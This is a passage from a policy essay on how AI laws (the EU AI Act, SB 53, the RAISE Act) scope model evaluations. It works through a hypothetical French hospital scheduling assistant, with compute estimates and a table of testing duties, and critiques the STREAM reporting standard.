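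These arguments are strongest for a model that already does real work inside the company and weakest for a prototype used only for experiments. But Andrš also quotes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role" in the Hugging Face breach. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) thinks OpenAI was required to report that incident, but that developers may not have to report future ones.

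The Commission's inquiries may settle some of this. In late August it confirmed that it had sent developers its first requests for information, which focused on systemic risk. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the breaches, including whether any victims were in the EU. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or be delayed until January. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. It can fine developers up to 3% of their yearly sales.

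A research exemption makes sense because a university shouldn't need a regulator's permission to train an experimental model. But an exemption that depends on release treats a model as harmless until then, which is the product-safety assumption that Korzekwa criticized in 2023. Illinois has partly moved away from that assumption. According to the Huxiu commentary, its new AI safety law names development as well as deployment, although the main disclosure duties still begin at deployment. SB 53's assessments of internal use also fill part of the gap for the largest companies.

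### A ban aimed at one use

Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or material showing child sexual abuse. This is the clearest case of an EU rule aimed at a single use, but it covers more than a system's stated purpose. Under the amendment, a provider breaks the law if making such material is the system's intended purpose, or if it is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks adequate safeguards.

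A company that sells a general photo editor therefore has to find out whether users can make these images with it, including by bypassing its safeguards in foreseeable ways. The rule names a use, but the provider can comply with confidence only by testing what the system can do. Tests involving child abuse material carry their own legal risks, and the amendment allows testers to rely on a defence for legitimate work only where national law provides one.

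The ban covers exposed genitals, buttocks and female breasts, as well as sexually explicit activity. It excludes partly nude pictures in which no intimate parts show, so many of the bikini pictures of women that Grok published in the winter of 2025–26 would probably fall outside it.

Fine-tuned image models are another weak point. A provider whose system wasn't meant for such images is liable only if users can make them "without requiring significant technical modification". The amendment doesn't specify whether retraining an open model on a few photographs of one woman is significant. If it is, the original provider has no duty under this ban to prepare for it. The ban also covers deployers who use a system to make such images, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) notes, and criminal law may apply to the person who makes them.

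### A hospital's scheduling assistant

Suppose a small software company makes a scheduling assistant for a public hospital in France. It downloads an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters and fine-tunes it on old appointment records and messages. The assistant answers patients, books their appointments and fills cancelled slots.

The numbers here are invented, but they are realistic. A common estimate of the computing operations needed to train a model is

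operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

If the original developer trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, it used about 6 × (3 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 2.7 × 10^24 operations. That is roughly a quarter of the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk and under 3% of California's. The software company's fine-tuning on 50 million tokens took about 9 × 10^18 operations. To become the provider of a new general-purpose model, the company would have to use more than a third of the original total, or 9 × 10^23 operations, which is 100,000 times what its fine-tuning took.

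| Rule | What the model's developer must test | What the software company or hospital must test |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Nothing | Nothing while the assistant only books routine appointments |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Nothing for severe risks, as the model is below the threshold | Nothing, as the fine-tuning is too small |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Nothing | Nothing |
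| Company frameworks | Whatever it has promised, if it has a framework | Nothing |
| NIST's risk framework | Voluntary | Voluntary |

The hospital does have some duties. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains that chatbots must now tell people they are dealing with an AI. Data-protection law will probably require an assessment of the risks to patients' records. From 9 December 2026, a new EU liability directive will treat software as a product, which should make it easier for injured patients to claim compensation. The directive gives the software company a good reason to test the assistant but doesn't specify what to test.

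None of the rules in the table requires anyone to check what the assistant does when a patient trying to move an appointment mentions that she has chest pain. It might give her bad advice, or simply offer her a new appointment. Such misuse is easy to foresee, but the duty to consider foreseeable misuse applies only to high-risk systems. The rules also don't require anyone to check whether fine-tuning has weakened the model's safeguards, or whether the assistant offers later appointments to patients who write in poor French. Other laws forbid discrimination but don't generally require testing for it before a hospital starts using the software.

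If the hospital lets the assistant rank patients in the emergency department, the assistant becomes a triage system, which is on the high-risk list. Allocating nurses' shifts according to their behaviour or personal traits is also on the list. Once the postponed duties apply, whoever changes the assistant's purpose has to assess the new use. They would have a right to a written agreement with the model's supplier about the information they need, even if the model is open. It's hard to see how such an agreement would work with a developer that has never heard of the hospital.

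An assistant that silently drops a follow-up appointment for a patient with suspected cancer is a less obvious case, between routine booking and triage. Under the 2026 amendment, tools used solely for non-safety matters such as "service efficiency" are not safety components, but a system is one if its failure would endanger health. This test matters only when the assistant is part of a regulated product. The dropped appointment might therefore make the assistant high-risk if it is built into a medical device but not if it is sold as separate office software, although the patient would come to the same harm.

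If the developer had used ten times as much computing power, it would have had to assess the systemic risks, and a good evaluation would have included fine-tuning and tools. The hospital would have learned something from that about the model's capacity for cyberattacks, but very little about how it handles chest pain.

### What a wider scope costs

Requiring tests for every risk raises serious objections. Drawing out a model's full capabilities takes skilled people and a lot of computing time, and a trial with human participants can last months. If every small software company had to do this for every assistant, many would give up or fill in the forms without doing the work. Laws about models avoid much of this problem by covering only a few developers, who have already spent millions of dollars on training and can afford the tests.

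The laws select those developers by training compute, which is a weak proxy for danger. The EU and California can't both have the right threshold, since a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations exceeds the EU's but not California's. Additions made to a model after training weaken the proxy further. Davidson and colleagues found that most of the additions they studied were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute. With such an addition, a model trained with 3 × 10^24 operations could match one trained with 1.5 × 10^25 on the relevant task, yet the EU would presume systemic risk only for the second.

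The best defense of the computing-power threshold is that it is used to determine who has to test, not to measure how dangerous a model is. Before training starts, a developer knows roughly how much computing power it will use, but nobody knows what the model will be able to do. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if the evidence warrants it, but somebody must first gather that evidence, which is less likely for a model that nobody had to test.

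*Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that researchers who publish models alongside their papers may face the same rules as Google or Meta, without the time, budget or expertise to comply. This concern seems overstated for the rules on dangerous capabilities, because few university groups could afford to train a model with 10^25 operations. It is more reasonable for paperwork. The Act exempts open-source models below the systemic-risk level from much of the paperwork, but BCLP notes that a licence limited to research or non-commercial use doesn't qualify. An academic who adds that restriction out of caution could therefore have more duties than one who allows unrestricted use.

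The 2026 amendment responds to some of this with simpler documents and lower maximum fines for smaller companies. These changes reduce the cost of complying without narrowing the risks that a provider has to consider. That seems a better compromise than exempting small companies altogether, because having only twelve employees does not make a company's assistant any safer for the hospital's patients.

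### What a report has to state

Readers can judge the scope of an evaluation only if the developer describes the evaluation properly. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, developed with advice from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society. The standard covers the quality of the report, and readers still have to judge the quality of the test.

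Several of its requirements bear directly on scope. The developer should say:

- which threat the test is relevant to, and what result would show that the model does or doesn't have the worrying ability
- exactly which version of the model it tested, and which safeguards were active
- how it tried to bring out the model's abilities, and how many times it ran the test
- which people or other tools it compared the model with
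- what evidence would prove its conclusion wrong, and how long evaluators had to interpret the results before release

The gpt-oss tests show why the second item matters. A report that gave the released model's score of zero on one biology test without mentioning its refusals would have been accurate but badly misleading. McCaslin and colleagues say that some developers have published results only for models with safeguards applied, so readers learn little about what happens when someone removes them.

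Some details, such as example questions, could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving those details to an independent body and publishing its statement that it has seen them. Even with this option, Gupta and colleagues report, no model report met all of the standard's criteria when the standard's creators checked.

The hospital could ask its supplier for a one-page version that states whether the supplier tested the fine-tuned model or relied on the original developer's results, whether the assistant had access to patient records during the tests, and who played the patients. A supplier that had tested only polite requests to change an appointment would have to say so, and someone at the hospital might then notice that the tests didn't cover a patient who reports chest pain.

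STREAM's checklist has one large omission for this purpose, because every item concerns a test that the developer ran and none covers the risks it decided not to test. A developer could meet the whole standard for biology without mentioning that it never tested for hacking risks. Adding a short list of untested risks, with a reason for each, would take almost no effort, and an outside auditor could check it.
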